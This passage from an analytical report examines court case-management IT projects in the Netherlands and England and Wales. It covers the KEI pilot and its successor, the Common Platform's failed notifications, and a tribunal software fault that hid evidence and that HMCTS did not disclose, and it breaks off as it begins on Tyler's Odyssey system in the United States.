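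| Commercial claims with lawyers | Voluntary test from September 2016, compulsory at two courts from September 2017 | Yes, after a voluntary trial with a few cases | Ended in October 2019 |

By Reiling's test, the bankruptcy and asylum systems succeeded. The system for commercial claims, which was supposed to bring compulsory digital litigation to ordinary civil cases, also went live, but the courts then abandoned it. Going live is a weak test of success, since California's civil system also went live and the programme was still not a success.

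The software also caused the two courts daily practical problems and cost about €1.5 million in 2018 in implementation, maintenance and lost productivity, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2019), the memorandum explaining the bill that ended the pilot. New commercial claims fell to 78 per cent of the 2017 level in Gelderland and 81 per cent in Midden-Nederland, compared with 98 per cent elsewhere. The Council inferred that litigants were avoiding the two courts. That seems likely, though they may have been avoiding the new rules as much as the software. Lawyers may also have hurried to file before September 2017, which would have inflated the baseline.

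Cost and delay also matter when the budget already assumes the savings. The Council had planned to abolish up to 49 per cent of administrative jobs at the district courts. After the reset, it lowered the target to 40 per cent and admitted that staff faced longer uncertainty. Lawyers and bailiffs had also spent money preparing, and the bailiffs' software supplier needed at least a year and a half to build its connection.

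Reiling is more persuasive on the causes. In 2014 the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had warned against reforming procedure and digitalising it in one operation. Late in the drafting, legislators added an article that let claimants have a bailiff notify the defendant before they filed the case with the court. This overturned a design that Reiling's team had already built. In its own analysis, the Council for the Judiciary also listed the article among the causes of the overrun, and it attributed the progress on bankruptcies partly to the absence of new legislation. Still, it had based its plans on a simplification that parliament had not yet approved, and the reviewers found that nobody had worked out the consequences if the simplification did not happen.

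### A law that depended on software

The government had planned to apply the new law first at the two pilot courts and extend it to the others six months later. When the rollout stopped, the Netherlands had two versions of its Code of Civil Procedure in force. One applied to commercial claims at the pilot courts and to the Supreme Court, which had its own digital portal, and the other applied everywhere else. A claimant's deadlines and the form of the opening document could depend on the district.

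Starting at two courts limited the damage, as an early adopter site should. But those courts could not simply go back to the old system, because the law required parties to use the new one. Ending that requirement took an emergency act, for which the government skipped public consultation and asked the Council of State for urgent advice. A decree in the official gazette, the Staatsblad (2019), set the end date at 1 October 2019. By then the two courts had worked under different rules from the others for 25 months instead of the planned six, and more than 14 of those months came after the minister announced that the rollout would not go ahead. Pending cases stayed under the pilot rules unless the parties agreed to switch.

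Parliament had also approved a simpler procedure, but most of it could not start because the software did not work. The emergency act kept the rules that gave judges more freedom at hearings, which needed no software, and applied them to every court. The government could not say when the remaining changes would follow.

A government can avoid much of this by separating the legal reform from the digital one, or by keeping digital filing voluntary until the system has been shown to work. The asylum system came close to the second approach, with two years of pilot use before digital filing became mandatory. In November 2018 the Council adopted this approach for all other cases. It planned to start each type of case with voluntary digital filing under existing procedural law, and to make filing mandatory only if the results were good.

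### Digital Accessibility

The successor, Digitale Toegankelijkheid (Digital Accessibility), started in early 2019 with a narrower aim. Parties would be able to file documents, read their case file and exchange messages with the court online, while the courts' internal procedures would stay largely the same. The Council moved the aim of shortening cases out of the digital programme. It maintained that the benefits to society of about €270 million a year were unaffected, although most of that figure had come from shorter cases.

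The project covered 16 types of civil and administrative case, with about 900,000 cases a year. Its budget from 2020 was €23.8 million, plus €6 million for introducing it in the courts. The minister made the money conditional on an assessment by the Bureau ICT-toetsing (BIT), the government's IT review office. According to Computable, he wanted the assessment to be positive.

Bureau ICT-toetsing's *Definitief BIT-advies project Digitale Toegankelijkheid* (2020) judged the smaller scope sensible after KEI but concluded that the project was taking unnecessary risks. The project relied on a new architecture, new technical components and a new cloud service at once, and the judiciary's IT staff had little experience with any of them. Three of the selected components had already turned out to be unsuitable. The architecture was meant to provide flexibility and room to grow, but nobody had specified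 how much of either the project needed.

The successor's budget was too high, whereas KEI's had been too low. The project team had compared several estimating models, taken the highest figure from the one with the widest range, and added safety margins. The first stage's cost per unit of functionality was many times the market rate. BIT feared that the team would spend the surplus on extras that complicated the system. It advised moving the margins into a separate risk budget that only the steering group could release.

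The team had also been cautious in ordering the work. It began with small, simple types of case, so the system would serve less than a tenth of the 900,000 cases by mid-2022. BIT understood the choice but warned that the public would wait too long for any benefit, and that outside parties would press for temporary solutions, as they already had for uncontested debt claims. It suggested handling some high-volume types of case earlier. Dekker, the minister, sent the advice to parliament in October 2020 and wrote that he endorsed the Council's response.

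The team had planned to finish the last types of case in 2024, but the judiciary was still adding users in November 2026. From 2 November, mental health institutions and hospitals could communicate digitally with the courts in compulsory-care cases, according to Rechtspraak's *Digitaal procederen in familie- en jeugdzaken vanaf 2 november mogelijk voor GGZ-instellingen* (2026). The judiciary presented this as opening digital litigation in family and youth law to a new group of professionals. The gradual approach is evidently still in use, although one extension is little evidence of how many of the 900,000 cases now run digitally.

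### Outside review by law

KEI's reviewers had worked for the Council, which did not have to respond to their advice. The BIT grew out of the parliamentary inquiry into public IT and began as a temporary office. Its job was to judge, before any IT project of more than €5 million started, whether the project was likely to succeed. After the reset, the Council agreed to join the system in a way that suited the judiciary's position. Dekker thought closer outside involvement did not threaten judicial independence, because running IT is part of managing the courts and does not affect how judges decide cases.

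An advisory council, the Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (AcICT), has since replaced the BIT. According to AcICT, an act that took effect on 1 July 2024 made it permanent and independent of the bodies it reviews, which include ministries, the police and the Council for the Judiciary. These bodies must report every project with an IT component above €5 million, and AcICT selects those with the greatest risk or impact. Either house of parliament can ask for advice, and AcICT can also start an investigation itself.

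The council cannot stop a project, but its advice is normally public, and a minister who wants to depart from it must argue the case in cabinet. Ministers also write to parliament about what they will do, usually within the legal limit of 28 days. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing's *Jaarrapportage 2025* (2026), the council's annual report, lists 20 pieces of advice in 2025 and more than 150 over ten years. Ministers said they would follow nearly all of the 2025 advice, but often without saying how or by when, which makes it hard for parliament to check whether they do. KEI's managers had accepted advice and then failed to act on it, so a duty to reply is only a partial remedy. The minister gave the reviewers' advice on Digital Accessibility more force than the act does by withholding the project's money until they had reported.

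The Senate has used its right to request a review of the IT changes that public bodies must make before a new Code of Criminal Procedure can take effect. The Adviescollege ICT-toetsing sent its advice on 12 May 2026.

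## England and Wales: the Common Platform for criminal courts

Criminal courts and prosecutors in England and Wales deal with the same cases but have traditionally kept separate records. In 2012 HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the government agency that runs the courts, and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor, began a joint project to replace both sets of records with one case management system, the Common Platform. They abandoned the shared design in 2021. HMCTS finished installing a version for the courts alone in July 2023, and every criminal court now uses it.

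There were good reasons to replace the old software. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the UK Parliament, reported in *Early progress in transforming courts and tribunals* (2018) that courts and tribunals were running more than 70 ageing systems. Software was also one of several causes of waste in the criminal courts, where only about half of trials went ahead as planned in 2016 and the Crown Prosecution Service spent some £20 million in 2016–17 preparing cases that never went to court.

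The Common Platform later became part of a wider programme to modernise the courts, which HMCTS launched in 2016. The programme's 44 projects ranged from online divorce applications to the sale of court buildings, and by 2021 its budget was £1.3 billion. HMCTS had spent £1.1 billion of this by December 2022, including £286 million on criminal courts, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023), the fullest account of the platform's troubles. HMCTS expected the platform to save about £900 million, a quarter of the gross savings forecast for the whole programme. HMCTS's funding fell each year in line with its forecast savings, so delays put pressure on its budget, as they had in the Netherlands.

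### One system for courts and prosecutors

HMCTS and the CPS considered several designs at the start and chose a single system for both organisations, in which prosecutors, court clerks and judges would work from the same information and nobody would have to enter it twice. They recognised that this was the riskiest option, because it required the most change, but believed it would bring the greatest benefits. They ruled out some alternatives without fully appraising them, including a new system for the courts alone that would connect to the CPS's existing software.

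HMCTS could not give the auditors the first business case or some other early documents, so it is hard to say how carefully anyone weighed the choice of a shared record. Sharing a record removes a common source of error, because details can change or go missing when staff copy them between systems. But it also ties two organisations to the same schedule, so a problem with one's requirements can delay the other. The project team added to this risk by building the CPS's functions before the core court functions, although it did not clearly understand what the CPS needed. It used agile development, which should suit uncertain requirements, but HMCTS and the CPS found it harder to manage at this scale than they had expected.

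Outside reviewers noticed the problems early. The Major Projects Authority, then the government's watchdog for large projects, doubted the project would succeed and called for urgent action, according to CIO's *Leveson calls for justice system to make better use of technology*. In 2018 the National Audit Office named the Common Platform as the part of the court reforms at greatest risk of missing its goals.

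HMCTS and the CPS originally expected the system to be in use nationally by March 2018. In 2017 the project board kept the single system but removed features it thought non-essential, including some automation, and moved the completion date to December 2020. In 2018 the board recommended an interface to the CPS's existing software after all, because the risk was growing, but ministers did not approve it. In 2019 the board instead concentrated on the courts' functions, which gave it more time for the CPS's. By 2021 the pandemic had left the courts with a large backlog, and the board decided that a single system was too risky for both organisations. HMCTS would build a system for the courts only and link it to the CPS through interfaces.

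HMCTS wrote off £22.5 million, mostly for functions built for the CPS that nobody would now use, but also for some earlier work that it could not reuse. The detour cost more than the write-off shows, because the CPS had to pay for its own side of the interfaces from a separate budget, although the original budget was meant to cover the whole shared platform. The detour also caused delays. HMCTS began testing its side of the interface only in May 2022 and had not finished by January 2023.

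HMCTS estimated that the new design would reduce the project's benefits by £9 million a year, or about 8 per cent, and would still meet users' needs. On that estimate, the write-off alone equalled two and a half years of the extra savings expected from the riskier design. HMCTS had earlier argued that running more than one system would reduce the benefits significantly, so at least one of its two assessments was probably wrong. The later one deserves some caution because HMCTS made it when it needed to justify changing course. Even so, a full appraisal in 2012 would have compared the two designs before anyone spent money on either.

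### Derby and the national rollout

The first early adopter site, Derby, went live in September 2020. HMCTS paused the rollout the next month to investigate why the system was slow. An interim evaluation in December found that the system was generally working as expected, but that staff had to step in manually more often than planned. It also recorded a concern that notifications might not always reach other criminal justice agencies. This was the only evaluation HMCTS had when it decided in February 2021 to go ahead nationally. The national rollout began in March, two months before the last of the 19 early adopter sites started using the system.

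The pandemic explains some of the haste, because it had already delayed the first sites, kept senior staff busy elsewhere and made face-to-face training difficult. But HMCTS also had a deadline of December 2021, after which it hoped to start making the savings. It did not ask for more time when it revised the reform programme's business case that year, although it did ask for more money.

HMCTS suspended the rollout from August 2021 to March 2022, when just under half of the courts were using the system, because it was slow and several major incidents had disrupted live cases. In June 2022, HMCTS's *Bringing Common Platform to more criminal courts* (2022) reported that upgrades and a full review had significantly improved the system's speed and stability. Users also told the auditors that stability had improved. Yet between March and October 2022, HMCTS recorded 231 critical incidents that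 affected users nationally, almost one a day.

HMCTS had 19 early adopter sites, compared with two in the Dutch programme, but did not leave enough time to learn from them. Evaluations of these sites in June and November 2021, three and eight months into the national rollout, found that administrative work in magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious offences, had not fallen as expected.

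### Criteria without a pass mark

HMCTS's criteria for rolling the platform out nationally were that it should not make the courts' service worse and should work as expected, with only limited temporary processes. But HMCTS never specified how it would judge whether the platform met these criteria. For example, it did not define "limited", so a manager under pressure to meet the deadline could always argue that the system was good enough.

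HMCTS had planned four temporary processes to bridge gaps between the new platform and the old systems. By the end of October 2022 it had registered more than 200, plus 250 workarounds, and 50 of them were still active. Some gaps were so large that staff had to remove a case from the platform and enter it again in the old software. This could happen when someone committed a new offence while serving a suspended sentence, which is common. If a case had several defendants, staff had to re-enter the details of every defendant and every past hearing. HMCTS had expected to remove cases only in exceptional circumstances, but in December 2021 it found that courts were removing a large proportion of them.

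HMCTS later reviewed its own testing and found similar gaps. New developments had no exit criteria, and testing did not focus on the greatest risks. The people involved were keen to add features but knew little about the quality of each release. California's court administrators had at least put numbers in their exit criteria. Numbers would not have made the Common Platform work, but a limit of, say, ten active temporary processes would have forced HMCTS to delay the rollout or explain why it had exceeded the limit.

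### One notification in a hundred

When a court makes a decision, other agencies often have to act on it. For example, if a judge orders a defendant to wear an electronic tag, the company that fits tags has to know. The Common Platform notified these agencies by email. In September 2022 HMCTS found that the system had failed to send 3,011 important notifications between June 2021 and August 2022, about 1 per cent of the total, because it could not cope with the volume. HMCTS paused the rollout for two weeks and carried out a look-back review.

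The review covered all 3,011 cases. HMCTS judged that 367 of the failures could have affected the outcome of a case and examined those in more depth. It found that 23 per cent of these, or about 84, had disrupted the criminal justice process. In 35 cases, a person who should have been wearing a tag did not have one. The 3,011 cases were about 1 per cent of the important notifications the system handled, which implies a total of roughly 300,000, or between 200,000 and 600,000 allowing for rounding.

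| Stage | Notifications | Share of about 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| System failed to send | 3,011 | 1% |
| Failure could have affected the outcome | 367 | 0.12% |
| Failure disrupted the process | about 84 | 0.03% |
| Person went without a tag | 35 | 0.01% |

On these figures the system sent 99 per cent of its notifications, and only about one in 3,600 led to a known disruption. A supplier could present that as a good result, but these rates give every message the same weight. Most of the failures turned out to be harmless, while a few involved court orders restricting people whom a judge had decided to monitor. The known disruptions amounted to about five or six cases a month for 15 months.

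Without a repair, the failure rate would probably also have risen above 1 per cent. The volume of notifications caused the failures, and that volume would have grown because about a quarter of the courts had yet to join when HMCTS found the fault.

Ordinary testing could easily have missed the problem. If one message in a hundred fails at random, a test of 100 messages has a 37 per cent chance of showing no failures. A test of 1,000 has about a 76 per cent chance of including none of the failures that went on to disrupt a case. Heavy traffic caused these failures, so a small test on a quiet system might have found none, however often the team repeated it. HMCTS needed to test the system under the load expected from national use.

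It also needed a way to detect missing messages, because a company that never receives an instruction to fit a tag has no reason to suspect that one exists. The District of Columbia court required interfaces to report failed transmissions, and a similar rule would have suited these notifications better than any percentage target. HMCTS could then have dealt with each failure within days. Instead, the fault lasted for more than a year, although the Derby evaluation had raised this concern before the national rollout began. HMCTS's extended review recommended replacing email with a more robust way of exchanging data.

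HMCTS could at least identify every failed message afterwards, and so check them all. It did the checking itself, because it both developed the system and ran the courts that used it.

### What court staff said, and the agency's reply

The National Audit Office visited four courts between July and September 2022 and held five group interviews with solicitors, barristers and magistrates. The sample was small, and the auditors did not examine the software itself. Users saw some benefits, such as being able to view cases from both magistrates' courts and the Crown Court, which tries serious offences. Overall, they felt the problems far outweighed the benefits.

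Many of the complaints were about recording judges' and magistrates' decisions, which staff now had to do live in court. They had to check high-risk entries such as bail orders themselves while managing the hearing, and the system had fewer built-in quality checks than the old process. If a page timed out, they could lose what they had just entered. Some courts listed fewer cases a day to allow for the extra time this took.

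According to HMCTS, a case in the magistrates' courts cost £113 from April to June 2022, compared with £93 before the reforms and the £81 it had expected by then. A Crown Court case cost £2,501 instead of £2,093. HMCTS named the Common Platform as one of the reasons, but the pandemic had also raised costs and barristers had been on strike, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase the software caused.

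HMCTS accepted some of the criticism. It had added functions and live online support in response to complaints, and in October 2022 it introduced a formal way for users to report problems and receive an answer. Staff had complained that the agency would not investigate without specific examples, which they had little time to collect during hearings. HMCTS said it was confident of achieving the financial benefits of reform but might need longer.

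HMCTS continued the rollout and completed it in July 2023, according to its *Common Platform update to barristers* (2023). Government Transformation's *Common Platform goes live in 'major milestone' for the digital system* reports that the justice minister Mike Freer said the platform would reduce errors and let everyone involved in a case see vital details quickly. A month before HMCTS announced the completion, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, had published a critical report on how HMCTS was implementing the reforms, according to UKAuthority's *Common Platform now live in all criminal courts*. The report came within weeks of an announcement that the reform programme would not finish until 2025.

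### A smaller platform

In early 2024, although the platform was live in every court, HMCTS dropped its plan to have it replace the Digital Case System, which lawyers and judges had used since 2016 to store and read Crown Court documents. HMCTS's *Completing Reform* (2024) attributes the decision to users' feedback that the older system worked well. *HMCTS cancels part of controversial Common Platform rollout* (Markson, 2024) reports that Nick Goodwin, the agency's chief executive, gave the Public Accounts Committee another reason, protecting the "operational performance" of the criminal courts. Both reasons are believable, since keeping software that people like is often sensible and the Crown Court already had a serious backlog.

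The Common Platform remained the official court record in both magistrates' courts and the Crown Court, and by February 2024 it had handled more than 1.3 million cases. HMCTS still had to add functions and fix defects before it could switch off Libra and Xhibit, two of the old systems the platform was meant to replace. The 2015 business case had also promised that defendants without a lawyer would be able to see the prosecution's case online and follow its progress, but in 2024 HMCTS told a reader of its blog that these defendants received the documents on paper because it could not yet give them secure access.

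The reform programme closed at the end of March 2025, and HMCTS's *The Final Countdown* (2025) called it a "quiet revolution" that had moved the courts from paper to digital working. Nine features from the platform's reduced scope were still missing. HMCTS left them to its continuing development work, for which it had already engaged a company at a cost of up to £30 million, outside the programme's budget. The original business case was too vague for the auditors to tell whether that money would pay for new ideas or for work the programme should have finished. This also makes the platform's final cost difficult to establish. The Judiciary of England and Wales (2019) gave the platform's cost as £270 million.

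In May 2026, according to the legal publisher LexisNexis, all criminal courts used the Common Platform, and Crown Court documents were still kept in the Digital Case System.

### The 2026 evaluation

Pilling, Hepner and colleagues (2026) give a much more favourable account of the wider reforms in *HMCTS Reform Evaluation*. They are researchers at the Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for HMCTS. They found strong evidence that digital services had made the system more just, proportionate and accessible for the public. Most public users were satisfied, and most cases moved faster. By the second quarter of 2025, 95 per cent of people applying for a divorce without a lawyer did so online, up from 3 per cent in 2019. For probate, the legal process of dealing with a dead person's property, the figure rose from 40 to 81 per cent.

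These findings are of limited use for judging the Common Platform. They come from civil, family and tribunal services, which run on a different system, Core Case Data, where a separate fault hid some documents. Members of the public also have almost no contact with the Common Platform, apart from a service for minor offences that a single magistrate can decide. Its users are court staff, judges and lawyers, and the evidence for such professionals was weaker even in the other courts, where judges had more administrative work than before and lawyers often used the online services because they had to.

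Digital services may look faster partly because simpler cases are more likely to go through online, and the researchers had no standard measure of case complexity. People whose main language was not English or Welsh waited longer on average. Satisfaction with a service does not show that it is cheaper to run. In mid-2022 a divorce cost HMCTS £128 to process, compared with £123 before the reforms and a target of £52, partly because staff had to finish more than half of the online cases by hand.

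The evaluation's interviews about how HMCTS carried out the reforms did cover the criminal courts, and their findings largely agree with the audit. Staff said timetables were still too optimistic after every revision. HMCTS said it was using agile development but fixed the dates and budgets in advance, which left little room to change course. It released early versions with only the minimum features, and many judges took them for faulty products. Common Platform users said recorded online lessons were not enough, and judges wanted a practice version with invented cases so that their mistakes would not affect real people.

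Interviewees also described a dependence on outside consultants that the audit had barely discussed. HMCTS's case study *Common Platform* presents the system as designed and developed in-house. But early in the reforms the agency lacked technical staff, and consultants filled the gap, including in senior posts. They shaped the IT infrastructure and wrote standard procedures, while HMCTS's own employees struggled to judge the quality of their advice. One employee complained that decisions from that period were "set in stone" and that the courts had to adapt to the technology. These are recollections from across the whole programme rather than an audit of the platform's contracts. But they suggest that a buyer that builds a custom system still depends on its suppliers if nobody on its staff can check their work.

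HMCTS plans a separate evaluation of the criminal reforms, which will include the police, prosecutors, prisons and probation. The evaluation will need better baseline data than the early reforms had, because the agency often launched services without first measuring how well the old ones worked.

### Plans for an AI scheduling tool

Ministers now want to use AI in scheduling criminal cases, which the courts call listing. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, recommended a national digital scheduling tool inside the Common Platform, according to LexisNexis. In February 2026 a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website included an AI-assisted listing tool among the government's first responses to the review. In October the government accepted, at least in principle, the great majority of Leveson's 180 recommendations, according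 to the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026). By then the backlog of criminal cases was at a record high.

As part of its reforms, HMCTS previously tried to link the platform to List Assist, the scheduling software it was introducing in other courts. It dropped the link after several delays because the integration was complex and threatened the rest of the programme.

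## England and Wales: documents hidden from view in tribunal cases

The Social Security and Child Support Tribunal hears appeals against government decisions on benefits and child maintenance. Appellants used to file on paper. According to *HMCTS Reform Digital Services Evaluation SSCS*, the reform programme that also produced the Common Platform let them appeal and send evidence online, and staff scanned anything that still came by post. A fault in the new software could hide some of that evidence from the judge. HMCTS identified the fault in 2023 and finished repairing it in January 2025, but did not tell judges or lawyers. The public found out in August 2025, when the BBC obtained an internal report.

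### How a document drops out of view

HMCTS's civil, family and tribunal services keep their cases in a shared database, Core Case Data. In *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, a written answer to Parliament, the justice minister Sarah Sackman (2025) said that the way some services interacted with this database could hide documents and data fields in certain cases. The answer gives no further technical detail. Faults of this kind can arise when two programs open the same case and the one that saves last writes back an older list of documents. A file added in the meantime stays in storage, but the case no longer points to it, so a judge who opens the case sees no sign that it is missing.

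The BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing* reported that medical records, contact details and other evidence were sometimes missing from case files used in court. It also reported that the software had overwritten some evidence, whereas HMCTS spoke only of documents that users could not see. In a look-back review, staff can recover a hidden document and ask a judge whether it would have mattered, but they may be unable to recover an overwritten one.

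Sharing a database also spread the risk across jurisdictions. HMCTS built its reformed services from common components so that it could modernise many courts at once. *Digital Reform and the Tribunal User Experience in the Modernised Tribunal Service* (Administrative Justice Council, 2026) describes this approach as a compromise between jurisdictions. A weakness in a common component can affect benefit appeals, divorces and probate at the same time. HMCTS insiders told the BBC that software faults had affected all of these, as well as employment and civil money claims. They also said that a different fault in the family courts had removed more than 4,000 documents from hundreds of cases, including some child protection cases. HMCTS reportedly repaired that fault after discovering it in 2023, but did not investigate whether it had changed any outcomes.

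### The warnings and the decision to stay silent

An HMCTS employee's formal whistleblowing complaint prompted the investigation behind the leaked report on data loss at the benefits tribunal. A senior IT professional from the Prison Service led the investigation. The investigators interviewed 15 witnesses, read incident logs and circulated their findings internally in November 2024. They found that senior technical staff had given warnings from 2019 onwards and that HMCTS took several years to react. They concluded that nobody knew the full extent of the damage because HMCTS had never investigated it comprehensively.

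The Ministry of Justice has a policy of not publishing whistleblowing reports, so the 2019 date rests on the BBC's account. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, dated the technical problems from 2020 to January 2025. The earliest warnings may have been about the general design of the software, which one insider said nobody had built "properly or robustly". If they were about this fault, it began before the official dates, and a look-back review that starts in 2020 would miss the first cases.

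By March 2024, a briefing for the chief executive of HMCTS had recorded the initial risk to proceedings as "high" and harm to court outcomes as "very likely". After a team checked some recent cases by hand, HMCTS lowered the risk rating to "low" and decided that "no further checks" were needed. The final repair came ten months later. Alex Chalk, then justice secretary, told the BBC that nobody had brought the review to his attention.

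According to the leaked report, managers kept the fault from judges and lawyers because telling them would be "more likely to cause more harm than good". This argument has some merit, because a general warning could have cast doubt on many sound decisions, and a judge who doesn't know which cases are affected can do little about those already closed. But the briefing's reassurance relied on staff spotting anomalies and correcting them in the ordinary course of work, and people are much more likely to notice a missing document if they know that documents have been going missing. For hearings still to come, judges could have asked both sides at the start to confirm what they had submitted, which would have taken a few minutes.

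### How the official position changed

In August 2025 HMCTS said that its internal investigation had found no evidence that the fault had affected any outcome, and that parties and judges had "always" had the documents they needed. According to the Law Gazette, HMCTS reasoned that courts do not rely on the database alone. In child protection cases, the local authority's lawyers usually prepare the bundle, the papers on which the judge decides, and the fault did not affect those bundles. In a benefits appeal, the department that made the decision prepares the bundle and the appellant can add to it. HMCTS said that if a document were missing, someone would notice at the hearing.

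The safeguard is convincing in child protection cases, where lawyers assemble the papers outside the system, but weaker in benefits cases. There, the opposing party prepares the bundle, and many appellants have no lawyer to check that their additions arrived. Some also choose to have the tribunal decide on the papers, so there is no hearing where someone could notice a missing document. An appellant who uploaded a doctor's letter and lost would probably assume the judge had read it and found it unpersuasive.

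On 22 September Sackman was still telling Parliament that there was no evidence "to date" of any effect on outcomes, though HMCTS was doing more checks. In a second written answer on 21 October, *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal*, Sackman (2025) reported that HMCTS had reviewed 455 potentially affected cases and found one in which a judge confirmed that a missing document could have affected the result. HMCTS had contacted the parties and offered them the chance to ask for a new hearing. It was also using new digital tools to check all of the some 700,000 cases from the affected period.

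One case out of 455 is a low rate, but it disproves the claim that judges always had the documents they needed. HMCTS had reason to doubt that claim from its first check, which found one case with a "potentially significant impact". Sackman did not say whether the two cases were the same.

### Reading the samples

That first check covered only part of the tribunal's work from the most recent three months. HMCTS identified 609 cases with potential problems and examined 109 of them, about 18 per cent. If it had chosen the 109 at random, one serious finding would suggest about five more among the other 500. If it had picked the most worrying cases first, the estimate would be lower. Either way, a serious finding was a reason to check the remaining files, and 500 is not many. Alan Woodward, a computer security professor at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that a finding of no impact made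 no sense on such a limited set of cases.

The Independent's *Hundreds of thousands of benefit cases to be checked for errors* gave a widely repeated figure based on the second sample, noting that around 1,500 of the 700,000 cases would be affected if they had the same error rate. The division is correct (700,000 / 455 is 1,538), but HMCTS took the 455 sampled cases from those it already had some reason to suspect, while the 700,000 are all the cases in the period, most of which the fault may never have touched. The estimate holds only if errors were as common across all the cases as in the sample.

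A better estimate would multiply the rate by the number of suspect cases, which Sackman did not give. As a rough guide, the first check found 609 suspect cases in three months. If that was typical, there would have been about 12,000 in the five years from 2020, or fewer than 2 per cent of the total. At a rate of one in 455, the outcome may have been affected in about 27 of them. The next table shows how this estimate changes with the number of suspect cases. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are wide because they rest on a single finding.

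| Suspect cases among the 700,000 | Possibly affected outcomes at 1 in 455 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 (projected from the first check) | 27 | 1 to 150 |
| 70,000 (one case in ten) | 150 | 4 to 850 |
| 700,000 (every case, as in the press estimate) | 1,500 | 40 to 8,500 |

The first row is the most plausible, but it is a projection from a single quarter, and HMCTS may have used a different test for "suspect" the second time. The first check's rate, one in 109, would give about 110 cases instead of 27. All these figures assume that reviewers could recognise an affected case. If the software overwrote an entire document, the case would look complete and a reviewer would pass it. The figures also count decisions that might have been different, and some would come out the same way at a new hearing.

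Sackman promised that once the work ended, HMCTS's chief executive, Nick Goodwin, would tell Parliament's Justice Committee how many cases were affected, whom HMCTS had contacted and what followed. By 11 November 2025 HMCTS had checked hundreds of thousands of appeals, according to BBC Radio 4's *The IT bug that's caused chaos in the courts* (2025). Goodwin wrote to the committee about the checks that day and again on 1 December. His third and last letter, *Correspondence from Nick Goodwin, Chief Executive of HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026), is dated 19 March and was published five days later. It is the most likely place to find the final count, which can't be determined from the sample of 455 or the press estimate.

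### Who decides whom to tell

HMCTS decided for itself how serious the fault was and whether anyone outside needed to know. Its procedures called for disclosure to judges and lawyers "where appropriate", which it determined using its own risk criteria. After the leak, ministers asked it to revise those criteria and improve how it handles risks that affect several services.

What triggers a duty to disclose matters more than how strong the duty is. A duty to disclose errors that changed an outcome would have required nothing of HMCTS in 2023, because it had not looked for any. If the duty had instead covered any fault that may have hidden evidence from a court, it would have applied as soon as HMCTS understood the problem. Appellants could then have asked for a new hearing up to two years earlier, when more of them would still have had their papers. Writing to everyone in 700,000 cases would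 have alarmed many people whose files were complete, but HMCTS could have limited this by telling judges and representatives at once and writing to individuals only in suspect cases.

HMCTS did not report the fault to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. It told the Law Gazette that the fault's "low impact" put it below the threshold for a report. HMCTS's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) lists five incidents that were reported to the regulator that year, and the hidden documents are not among them. In all five, someone saw or received information they should not have, and one of them concerned a single person.

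If the system had logged every document submitted and every document it displayed to the judge, HMCTS could have carried out the look-back by comparing the two lists and counting the mismatches. On the Common Platform it had been able to trace every failed notification. In the tribunal it began with a manual search of a few months' cases and used automated tools to search the whole period only after the leak. Those tools evidently had some records to work on, so HMCTS could perhaps have run a wider search in 2024. Even with good logs, a judge would still have to assess whether a missing document would have changed a decision.

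An independent inquiry would have taken the choice of sample away from the agency whose reputation was at stake. The March 2024 briefing had warned of "severe reputational impact to HMCTS". The Bar Council, which represents barristers, called for a comprehensive investigation and an audit of all the ministry's IT systems, and Chalk and the Liberal Democrats also wanted an inquiry. The ministry opened an internal assessment instead. The whistleblowing investigation is the best evidence that independence matters. Its leader, who came from the same ministry but from outside HMCTS, concluded that the extent of the damage was unknown, whereas HMCTS had concluded that the risk was low. An inquiry could also have established when the fault began and who introduced it. Sackman named ten main suppliers that had worked on the platform since 2016 but did not attribute the fault to any of them.

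Several insiders compared the affair with the Post Office scandal, in which the Horizon accounting software reported false shortfalls and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran its branches. Chalk also thought the two comparable, according to The Independent. In both cases, technical staff gave warnings, senior people were slow to accept them, and those affected heard nothing while the organisation expressed confidence in its system. The harm was different, because the Post Office used faulty data to accuse people of crimes, while HMCTS ran a tribunal that may have decided other parties' disputes on incomplete files. By October 2025, HMCTS had confirmed one possibly affected outcome. Horizon's aftermath also carries a warning for look-back reviews, because even a generous remedy can miss people when it depends on old records to find them. Parliament quashed convictions by statute in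 2024, yet the Ministry of Justice at first ruled that one assistant postmaster, Glenys Eaton, was not eligible. It conceded in November 2025 after 14 months, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from Howe+Co solicitors relating to their clients Mrs Glenys Eaton* (2026).

HMCTS's published error figures would not reveal another fault of this kind. It recorded 13,932 data incidents in 2025–26, which it put at 0.3 per cent of its work, and its chair wrote that the error rate "by any measure is low". But the count includes only incidents that someone has noticed and reported, and a hidden document can go unnoticed for years. In April 2026 an MP asked whether the ministry collected data on lost filings and document errors in the county courts, which hear most civil claims. In *County Courts*, Sackman (2026) replied that the information was "not held centrally".

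## United States: the Odyssey case system and dependence on one supplier

Many American courts buy a packaged case management system and configure it to their own rules, rather than commissioning software as HMCTS did. A common choice is Odyssey, sold by the Texas company Tyler Technologies. According to Tyler Technologies (2019), more than 1,000 counties in 28 states had Odyssey, about a third of all American counties, and 14 states had adopted it statewide. In California, 24 of the 58 superior courts were running it seven years after the state abandoned its own system.

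Tyler's position is stronger still in Texas, its home state. More than 90 Texas counties, with nearly 90 per cent of the population, were using Odyssey when Tyler Technologies announced a deal to supply the smallest counties as well. Another company release, *20 Largest Counties in Texas Now Served by Case Management Solution*, quotes an IT director in Jefferson County who chose the product because it had worked for neighbouring counties. That is a sensible reason to buy, but when many counties buy this way, each sale makes the next easier and leaves rivals with fewer customers to cite as references.

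Tyler has competitors. Seven companies bid when North Carolina sought a statewide system in 2018, according to The Assembly, a news outlet in the state. But a court benefits from competition mainly when it issues a tender, and North Carolina then signed a ten-year contract.

### Warrants and jail doors

Most of the documented harm from Odyssey rollouts happened at the joins between the court's records and those of the police and jails.

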